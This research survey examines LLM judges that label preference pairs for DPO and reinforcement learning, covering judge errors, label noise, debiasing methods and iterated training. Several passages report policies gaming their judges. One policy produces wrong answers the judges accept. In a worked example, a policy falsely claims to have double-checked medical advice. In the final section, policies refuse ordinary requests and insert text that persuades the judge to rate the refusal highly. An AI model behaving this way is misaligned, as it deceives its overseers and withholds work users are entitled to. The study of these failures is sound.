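Zhou proposes that a judge without the correct answer rates how plausible a response looks. Because some wrong answers look plausible, training rewards the policy for producing more of them. To test this, Zhou kept the original judge fixed and gave it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The newly convincing errors were shorter on average, so length bias can't explain them. When Zhou used the known answers to choose the preferred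 responses, the inflation disappeared, which suggests that the judge's labels, not DPO, caused it.

Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers that the model gave after training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of them and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%. A panel of these two and the original Qwen judge, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still passed 55%. This was the mildest of three runs, and the panel's average across them was 65%. Shared mistakes explain only a small part of the panel's pass rate. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers that three judges with the same individual rates but independent errors would still have passed 47%. Training directly against the panel gave even worse results, because the model learned to produce wrong answers that all three judges accepted.

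This experiment was an unusually bad case because about 80% of the answers were wrong, and the pass rate can exceed true accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 0.09. With a Gemma policy, the inflation appeared in three of five runs. The risk is therefore greatest when a policy fails most of the time, which could well be true of a policy correcting the drafts it finds hardest.

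### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring hardly helped, as it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. False positives fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer remained visible throughout. Hiding the policy's answer gave almost the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

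The method works because a judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7%. When Zhou used this judge to label the training pairs, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The better labels prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than the order of the steps. The policy solved only a fifth of the problems in its compact format, but the same model solved 93% as a judge, so it must have had more room to work them out. The judge also has to be able to do the task. In an experiment on programming problems, Zhou had a judge pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far its pass rate exceeded the true one. Committing to a solution first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23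 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but slightly widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of its own solutions wrong.

### What a judge could commit to for an essay or advice

Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or to tests that a program can run. The judge can't check an essay by writing its own and looking for a match.

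Some parts of an open-ended task have correct answers, though. In the capsule example, the judge could use the leaflet and the patient's question alone to write down that the patient should skip the missed capsule and take one at 10 pm. The filter would reject any reply that contradicted this, however kind or well written, and leave tone and clarity to an ordinary comparison.

For an essay, the judge could set its criteria before it sees either version, but it might choose bad ones. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives the example of a criterion requiring an answer to check its options in at least two separate steps. One answer gave its justification in a single step, and splitting that step in two made the answer no better. The criterion had seemed useful because editing another good answer to break it removed the same justification entirely. A filter using this criterion would reject good corrections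 just because they check their options in one step.

A judge could also write a complete response and use it as a reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested 11 models and found that skill at answering questions was only weakly related to skill at judging answers. Giving each judge its own answer as a reference strengthened the link. Answering skill then becomes a better guide for choosing a judge, but a judge's wrong answers will also distort its judgments. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes two ways of using references on open-ended tasks. The judge can choose the response that comes closer to the reference in quality and content, or simply the one that resembles it more. Judging by resemblance seems unwise when the judge wrote the reference, since it would systematically favour responses in the judge's own style.

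Another option, particularly well suited to corrective pairs, would be for the judge to first read only the draft and name its most serious fault, then check whether the correction fixes that fault without introducing another. A correction that merely adds polish would fail. The judge also shouldn't see scores from earlier rounds, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that seeing them compromises the independence of a new score.

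No one seems to have published a test of these ideas as filters for corrected essays or advice. The ideas also lack the guarantee that Zhou's method has in mathematics, where a wrong number rarely matches an independent correct answer. A dull essay can meet every criterion a judge lists, because the list may be incomplete.

### An audit of accepted revisions

*Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on filtering real revisions of prose. Its method, UCoE, improves a model's responses without training the model. A verifier scores a draft on several criteria and describes its weakest point, and the model then revises the draft once. UCoE accepts the revision if its total score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds the draft's by more than 0.01.

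The researchers audited these decisions on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks from many fields. Critic-7B, a model that had played no part in the decisions, scored each draft and revision:

| Policy | UCoE's decision | Revisions | Better than draft | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted | 158 | 99 | 33 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rejected | 309 | 132 | 123 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Accepted | 95 | 54 | 17 | 24 |
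| Qwen3.8-27B | Rejected | 375 | 143 | 129 | 103 |

Filtering raised the share of revisions that were real improvements from 49% to 63% for the smaller policy and from 42% to 57% for the larger. It also rejected 57% of the good revisions for the smaller policy and 73% for the larger. For the smaller policy, the filter accepted 43% of improvements and 25% of other revisions, a ratio of 1.7, well below the 3 in the worked example. Requiring revisions to pass two such filters with independent errors would raise the share of improvements to 74%, but would keep fewer than one in five of the good revisions.

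These figures depend on Critic-7B, which makes errors. Random errors would make the filter look worse than it is, while a bias shared by Critic-7B and the filter would make the filter look better. The average differences were also small, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so many of the "worse" revisions may have done little harm. Even so, this filter removes only some of the bad revisions and discards many good ones.

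One case from another benchmark shows how a bad revision can pass. A user asked for a function in a formula for the sum of squares, and the draft derived the right answer, n − j + 1. The verifier wrongly marked it incorrect because it depended on n. The policy then deleted the derivation and kept only the answer. The verifier marked this version correct, the total score rose from 0.17 to 0.95, and UCoE accepted the revision. A separate judge preferred the original draft.

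Here the verifier's main error was scoring the draft too low. Any pipeline that revises low-scoring drafts will include some that the judge scored too low, and their corrections can then look like improvements even if nothing important has changed. Scoring the draft again with a different judge would reduce this problem.

A filter can also detect one kind of fault well and another poorly. Xu and colleagues tested their verifiers on pairs made up of a good response and a copy damaged in a single way. One verifier preferred the original in 95 of 96 pairs when the damage was an unsupported claim, 71 of 96 when it was missing content, and only 57 of 96 when it was irrelevant material. The last result is worrying in a filter for corrections, because revisers often add text. UCoE therefore chooses verifiers by their accuracy on the type of fault they detect worst, so that high accuracy on other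 types can't make up for it.

### Whether judges can recognize their own mistakes

If the reviser is also the judge, it has to find errors it failed to avoid while writing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with short programming tasks. Each task came with about three tests, and a later project had added roughly a hundred more. A program counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs without running them and rated whether they were correct.

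Zhang measured how often a model rated a correct program above a false positive, where 50% is chance:

| Judge | False positives from its own programs | False positives from a much weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.7% | 89.4% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 63.9% | 78.6% |

The two columns use different programs, and a strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to find, so comparing the columns doesn't show that models are blind to their own mistakes. When the models judged each other's programs, they did about as badly as they did on their own, with every combination between 59% and 64%. Authorship may have a small effect in either direction, but the difficulty of the errors seems to matter much more.

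For a corrective pipeline, this suggests that replacing the reviser with another judge of similar ability may not catch many more errors. The evidence covers only two models and one set of programming tasks. Also, most of the false positives came from tasks for which the model had written no correct program, so the scores may partly reflect an ability to recognize tasks with weak tests.

### Discarding near-ties

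Another way to clean the data is to keep only pairs whose two scores differ widely. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so a near-tie with a nearly random label initially has as much effect as a pair with a clear winner.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that mislabelled and nearly tied pairs are common in preference datasets and that removing them improves the trained models. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 responses per prompt and also found that pairs with small differences trained policies poorly. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the average with one two below gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate about three points higher than the usual method did. Both papers study selected pairs, where discarding a near-tie loses little because other samples are available.

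Filtering can remove most of the data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required difference in rubric scores from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of pairs in which the chosen response came from a stronger teacher model also rose, from about 30% at the lower thresholds to between 35% and 38% at the higher ones.

In UCoE's results, a stricter threshold for accepting revisions gave a cleaner set but lost some real improvements. On a benchmark of 500 general requests, raising the required improvement from 0 to 0.05 cut the number of accepted revisions from 195 to 107. If every rejected revision counts as a tie, the published preference scores imply that wins exceeded losses by 94 among the 195 revisions and by 70 among the 107. These were single runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

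Filtering corrective pairs by score difference can also reduce coverage, the range of responses in the training data. A large difference is easiest to achieve when the draft is terrible. A correction that turns a good reply into an excellent one may gain only a point, so a high threshold would remove it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no direct way to make excellent responses more likely if they are missing from the data, and that filters should keep these responses as well as clear preferences. A threshold also can't remove a judge's biases. If a judge overrates length, the longest corrections will have some of the largest differences.

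A compromise would be to set a separate threshold for each kind of correction. Changing "take" to "skip" should produce a large difference on accuracy, so a near-tie there is a warning sign. An improvement in tone may produce only a small difference.

### Sending some pairs to people

A pipeline could keep near-ties and ask people to decide them. Human labels cost far more than an LLM judge's, so the hard part is choosing which pairs people should label.

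One method is to send people only the pairs on which a judge has low confidence. Li and colleagues tested this with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in place of people. JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without an explanation, decided the pairs on which it had high confidence and sent the rest, 31% of 1,610 pairs, to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. On JudgeBench, which is harder, JEV sent 65% of pairs to the stronger model, so the method would save people much less work on difficult material.

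The judges' confidence didn't help identify their mistakes on prose with no source to check against. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judged whether 200 general responses contained invented claims, and they agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time. Their average confidence was still above 0.9, and JEV's was no lower when it was wrong. Some of the human labels may be poor, and the researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra on this task. But using these judges' confidence to choose essays for human review would probably work no better than choosing them at random.

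Elaborate writing causes a similar failure. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better response was more elaborate and 7.9% of pairs where the worse response was. A polished but mistaken correction could therefore pass the check without anyone seeing it. Elaborate writing misled GPT-6 Astra much less. Its accuracy was 91.8% when the two responses shared a style and 90.1% when the worse one was more elaborate.

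Disagreement between two judges could also be used to choose which pairs people check. With the correlated judges from the first table, people would receive about 166 of the 1,000 pairs, of which 65 are real improvements. If they decided all of these correctly, the number of good pairs in the training set would rise from 508 to 572. The 70 bad pairs that both judges accepted would remain, because people would never see them, so the share that is right would rise only from 88% to 89%. Nearly all the benefit is in recovering good corrections. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that a new judge with a different name or prompt may add almost nothing to what the existing panel has already decided.

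To find mistakes that the judges share, people also have to check some pairs that every judge accepted. If 82% of those pairs were good, a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate that share to within about eight percentage points. The sample would also show which kinds of bad correction the judges were accepting.

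## How labelling errors pass into the trained model

Some bad pairs will get through any filter. If the judge errs at random, these pairs weaken the preferences that DPO learns, but if it errs in a consistent direction, they can reverse those preferences.

### Random errors

As with the patients who disagreed about reassurance, if a share p of the labels on similar pairs favours the correction, DPO learns a reward difference of log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose people prefer a certain kind of correction 90% of the time, a difference of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. A judge then flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favours the correction becomes

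0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and the learned difference falls to log(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05. The correction still wins, but by less than half the original margin.

In general, a flip rate of ε turns p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. As long as ε is below one half, the result stays on the same side of 50%, so with enough data DPO still favours the right response. Clear preferences lose the most:

| True preference for the correction | True reward difference | Preference after 20% flips | Learned difference |
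|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

If 20% of the labels are flipped, the learned difference can't exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however bad the draft is. A dangerous capsule reply and a merely clumsy one therefore get fairly similar penalties.

This calculation assumes that the policy averages over many similar pairs. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and over several passes a large policy can memorize each label, including the wrong ones.

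### Systematic errors

Suppose a correction is slightly worse than the draft, with a true reward difference of −0.5, so people prefer it 38% of the time. The judge adds 1.0 to the correction's reward because it is longer. This changes the difference to +0.5, so the judge prefers the correction with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62. A model trained with DPO on the judge's labels learns this difference and favours the worse response.

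More data does not correct this error. With 10,000 comparisons like this one, the estimate would be within about one percentage point of 62%, when the right answer is 38%.

With this judge, any longer correction looks like an improvement unless it is worse by more than 1.0. The bias also affects correctly labelled pairs. A real improvement of 0.5 looks like 1.5, so the policy learns to produce longer responses as well as better ones. Any other judge bias that usually favours the correction has the same effect.

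### Correcting the loss for random flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo random errors on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that does this, called robust DPO (rDPO). Write L for the DPO loss with the label as given and L_rev for the loss with the label reversed. Then

rDPO loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL_rev) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

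cDPO loss = (1 − ε)L + εL_rev.

This stops the policy from becoming too certain of any label, but it doesn't correct for flipped labels. In the example with 74% of labels favouring the correction, rDPO recovers the true difference of 2.20, whereas cDPO shrinks the learned difference further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, when a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, rDPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match DPO on clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%. They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels flipped. The average sentiment score was 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, while rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels.

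A newer and harder test was less favourable. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 general comparisons. A reward model then compared each policy's responses with those of a policy that DPO had trained on clean labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
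|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Although rDPO used the exact flip rate, it recovered only part of the lost performance. One possible reason is that its training loss has no minimum for an individual pair. L_rev grows without limit as the policy's probability for a label approaches 1, so subtracting it keeps pushing that probability higher.

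The last two methods adjust pairs individually. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives each pair a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it). At 0.5, the pair has no effect. The method starts from an ordinary DPO policy and lowers the weight of pairs whose labels that policy strongly contradicts. PLC-DPO mixes the loss for each label with the loss for its reverse, in proportions that depend on how strongly the policy agrees with the label.

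Both methods held up well, but probably not because they found the flipped labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the sound ones. PLC-DPO's adjustments fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance, yet it did equally well. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. They may work mainly by stopping the policy from fitting every label too closely, which would also help with clean data.

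There is also a limit to how accurately anyone can tell from a single label whether the judge flipped it, even if they know the true reward difference, d. If flipped and sound labels are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 10% for a difference of 2.20 and 38% for a difference of 0.5. When corrections improve the draft only slightly, no method could reliably find the flipped labels.

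### Why noise correction doesn't remove bias

These losses assume that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label. A judge that favours length breaks this assumption, and rDPO can then increase the error. In the length example, 62% of the labels favour the worse response. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, rDPO treats the 62% as a 70% preference weakened by noise. The learned difference in favour of the worse response then rises from 0.50 to 0.87.

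Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that depend on a weighted sum of features and measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. When labels were flipped at random, DPO's weights were about 22 degrees off on average, compared with about 9 degrees after training on the correct labels. When the flips were tied to an irrelevant feature, the weights were 34 degrees off, and none of the six correction methods brought this below 32 degrees. If a bias affects enough labels, the policy's own predictions contain it too, so they can't be used to check the labels.

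### Subtracting the judge's bias

Human labels can provide that check. Xia and colleagues use a small number of them to correct a much larger set of AI labels, in a method called debiased DPO:

1. The judge labels a large set of N pairs.
2. People label a smaller set of n pairs, and the judge labels those pairs as well.
3. On the smaller set, the method calculates the DPO loss with the judge's labels and with the human labels. The difference estimates how far the judge's bias distorts the loss.
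4. Training minimizes the loss on the large set minus this estimate.

Writing ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair, the full objective is

loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(judge's label) − (1/n) Σ w × (ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)),

where the first sum runs over the large set and the second over the small one. The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets, and it equals 1 if both come from the same source.

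The bracketed term is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it equals −Δ, where Δ is the policy's reward difference in favour of the judge's choice. Subtracting it adds wΔ to the loss, so each disagreement pushes the policy away from the judge's choice.

In the length example, the judge favours the correction in 62% of pairs, 24 percentage points more often than people do. Subtracting this bias leaves 38%, and the learned difference returns to −0.5. The estimate of the bias is imprecise when there are few human labels. If the judge and the person decide independently on each pair, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 13 points, so the corrected share could come out at 51%. With 1,000 labels, the margin is about 4 points.

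A companion method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), directly maximizes the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to one from the reference policy, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. It doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. At each step, the current policy generates one response to each prompt, the reference policy generates two, and the judge compares them. DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, based on the human-labelled pairs and reweighted to match the current policy. A variant, DIPO+, adds a term that uses only the human labels.

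### What the debiasing experiments found

Xia and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks, giving the judge a different artificial bias in each. For film reviews, it favoured the first response when the two had similar scores. For summaries, it chose the longer one if the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. For dialogue, it favoured text it was more likely to generate itself. These judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels.

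The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat a comparison text, which was either the starting model's review, a reference summary, or the preferred reply in an existing dataset.

| Training | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| Debiased DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO, target labels only | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
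| IPO, mixed labels | 70.2% | 65.6% | 58.8% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| IPO, target labels only | 89.5% | 78.3% | 63.6% |

IPO is the version of DIPO without the bias correction. Debiased DPO improved on ordinary DPO in every task, but it closed only 29% to 55% of the gap to training on target labels. DIPO+ came closer, but Xia and colleagues point out that its extra term also halves the effective penalty for drifting, which may explain part of its advantage.

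The "human" labels in these experiments came from a sentiment model for film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks. Haiku also judged the results on those two tasks. When a GPT-6 model not used in training was the judge instead, debiased DPO's advantage over DPO shrank slightly, to 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, and DIPO did slightly worse than IPO on summaries. The dialogue gains are uncertain because each result comes from a single training run and the dialogue scores have a margin of error of 1.9 points, which doesn't include differences between runs.

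With target labels for only 5% of the summary pairs, or about 740, debiased DPO still gained 2.4 points over DPO when evaluated by Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.4 when evaluated by the GPT-6 model. The benefit probably depends on how biased the labelling judge is. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), a similar method for image generators produced the largest gains where the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences.

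### Why reweighting is difficult for corrective pairs

The human-labelled pairs may come from an existing dataset, while the judge labels new responses. If long responses are rare in the existing dataset, it will understate the effect of a length bias. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labelled pair by how typical it is of the new ones:

w = (π_AI(y₁ | x) / π_H(y₁ | x)) × (π_AI(y₂ | x) / π_H(y₂ | x)).

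Here π_AI is the probability that the source of the judge-labelled pairs produces a given response, and π_H is the same probability for the source of the human-labelled pairs.

This formula treats the two responses as independent draws from the same source. A correction depends on its draft, so the weight would have to include the probability of the correction given that draft. Developers often can't calculate this probability when the reviser is a commercial model. Xia and colleagues avoid calculating probabilities by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, but it scores each response separately, so it would not detect the close resemblance between a draft and its correction.

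The more serious problem is a lack of overlap, because an ordinary preference dataset contains almost no pairs in which one response is a light edit of the other. Reweighting can't supply missing pairs, and where such pairs are present but rare, a few of them would get enormous weights and make the estimate very unstable. Limiting the weights reduces the instability but also weakens the correction. In the experiments, Xia and colleagues limited them to between 0.8 and 1.25. Setting the weight w to 1 instead lowered debiased DPO's score on summaries by only about half a point, so the results provide little evidence that reweighting can correct for a large difference between sources.

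It is simpler to have people label a random sample of the pipeline's own corrective pairs, which makes w equal to 1. The sample should come from the pairs that enter training, after any filtering. If the filter keeps only corrections that the judge prefers, every disagreement between people and the judge in the sample is a false positive. If 82% of the accepted corrections are real improvements, as in the earlier example of a filter with one judge, the corrected loss treats 18% of the labels as favouring the draft, which holds the typical reward difference to about log(0.82 / 0.18), or 1.52. The policy needs enough human-labelled examples of each kind of mistake to learn which corrections are bad. People also have to label a new sample as the policy changes.

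### Learning from a consistent difference in quality

Exact labels may matter less than this section suggests. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from a consistent difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses, even if neither is as good as the policy's own responses.

The main experiment in "The Delta Learning Hypothesis" used no judge. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response, and one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected response. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs with DPO raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised the score to 63.0.

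Even chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11.4 points below the policy, raised the policy's average by 2.1 points when the rejected responses came from an even smaller model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warned about a similar case, in which a good policy learns from pairs of worse responses. Their concern is well founded when the policy is trained to imitate the chosen responses. In another experiment, supervised training on weak chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

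The larger model doesn't always write the better response. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, but training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from model size alone. This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' results, where randomly flipping 20% of the labels clearly harmed DPO. The results probably differ because GPT-4o mostly disagreed about pairs of similar quality, whereas random flips affect clear and close pairs equally. Geng and colleagues' dataset was also far larger, which gives errors more chance to average out.

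They prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its quality is the cosine of its angle to the ideal vector, written α₀ for the student, α_c for the model that supplies the chosen labels and α_r for the one that supplies the rejected labels. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the other two. The student improves, at least at first, if

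(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × s,

where s measures how far that difference points along the student's existing errors. With thousands of dimensions and randomly chosen models, s is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and two other models with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random choices satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

### When a consistent difference helps corrective pairs

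The judge in a corrective pipeline may therefore not need to label every pair correctly, if the corrections are better on average and don't differ from the originals in other systematic ways. A developer could even skip the judge and always label the correction as preferred, as CLAIR does.

Real corrections may not meet these conditions. If the policy revises its own drafts, it is likely to make similar errors when writing and revising. A policy that already writes too much will probably add more text when it revises, which would make s large and positive and violate the proof's assumption that the errors are unrelated.

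An irrelevant difference can also have a large effect. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response, on pairs in which the chosen response had three and the rejected one had two. After training, it wrote 81.1 per response, making nearly every word a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, the number barely changed. The model had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond anything in the data. Corrections that are consistently a little longer than their drafts could similarly make a policy's responses much longer, whether or not each correction is an improvement.

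The quality gap also has to be large enough. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The revisions in UCoE's audit differed from their drafts by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The scales and judges differ, but self-revision may often produce gaps well below the useful range.

A stronger reviser would widen the gap but can cause another problem. Training on pairs of responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and its 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than it was before. Both responses in a pair became less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect this does harm when both are much better than the policy's own writing. The risk is smaller in a corrective pair because the rejected response is the policy's own draft. However, DPO also made CLAIR's good corrections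 less likely.

Most of the 11 benchmarks have known answers. Labels based on model size and labels from GPT-4o gave comparable results except on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark closest to open-ended writing, so the choice of labels may matter more for essays and advice than the averages suggest. Before training, a developer can at least compare the corrections with the drafts on average length, number of headings and similar features, because the policy is likely to learn any consistent difference.

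## Repeated training against a judge

In reinforcement learning or repeated rounds of DPO, the judge scores new responses as the policy changes. If it overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common, so the judge rewards it more often in the next round. A flaw that affected almost none of the first responses can eventually affect most of the later ones. A policy trained on a fixed dataset may also learn from the judge's mistakes, but only from those made on one set of responses.

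### How a small error grows

PACE, like most iterated forms of DPO, uses each round's policy as the reference policy for the next. The penalty for drifting therefore keeps the policy close to the previous round's model rather than the original one. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that once a policy has learned from bad labels, the next round starts from its errors and may amplify them.

In the ideal solution behind DPO, one round multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by e^(r/β) before rescaling, where β is the drift penalty. T rounds with the same rewards multiply it by e^(Tr/β), as would one round with a penalty of β/T. Four rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with a quarter of the penalty.

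Suppose 1% of the policy's replies about medicines end with a claim to have double-checked the advice, although nobody has. The judge gives these replies an undeserved bonus equal to β, and they are otherwise as good as the rest. Each round then multiplies their odds by e, or about 2.7:

| Rounds of training | Replies with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |
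| 8 | 97% |

A developer who read 50 replies after the first round would expect only one or two to contain the claim. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the speed will differ.

Even one pass over a fixed dataset can go too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods with seven strengths of drift penalty. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's own summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most were at their best after a quarter of the data. The win rates roughly followed a curve that earlier work had found for reinforcement learning,

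quality = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ reference).

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, and quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A length penalty didn't remove the decline past that point. People had labelled this dataset, so the decline can happen without a flawed AI judge. But a fixed dataset limits the judge's influence to responses that already exist.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

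Most of the evidence on policies exploiting LLM judges comes from GRPO. How strongly GRPO reinforces a response depends on its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If three replies score 5 and a fourth scores 9, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58. The update is the same whether the 9 reflects a better reply or a mistake by the judge.

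In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to compare judges that score a response immediately with judges that reason first. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and had it score about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. For the reasoning judges, they first trained the models to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then improved them with reinforcement learning.

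Three policies were then trained against each judge: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, during which the reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 separate prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose for a while and then collapsed. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent the collapse.

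Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving in the reference judge's assessment. Standard tests of the judges would not have predicted this difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
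| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Mostly collapsed |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the full 8B judge |

The full 8B reasoning judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict. Rubrics written by the reference judge raised the 14B judge's agreement above that of every reasoning judge, but policies trained against it still exploited it. A 1.7B reasoning judge only slowed the decline.

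### High scores for misleading text

The policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores without writing better responses. Their scores from the reference judge climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policies were declining ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay, and adding text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. One policy did this in all 100 responses they inspected. The researchers had already instructed the judge to resist such text. They then added rules aimed at this behaviour, but the reference judge still gave it high scores.

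The text also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's, the Llama-3.1-8B policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark as the Llama policy.

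Another experiment used judges that compare two responses, as a corrective pipeline would. Each response's reward was the share of the group's other responses that it beat. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge again exploited that judge, and the policy trained against the reasoning judge again learned to mislead. This second policy reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

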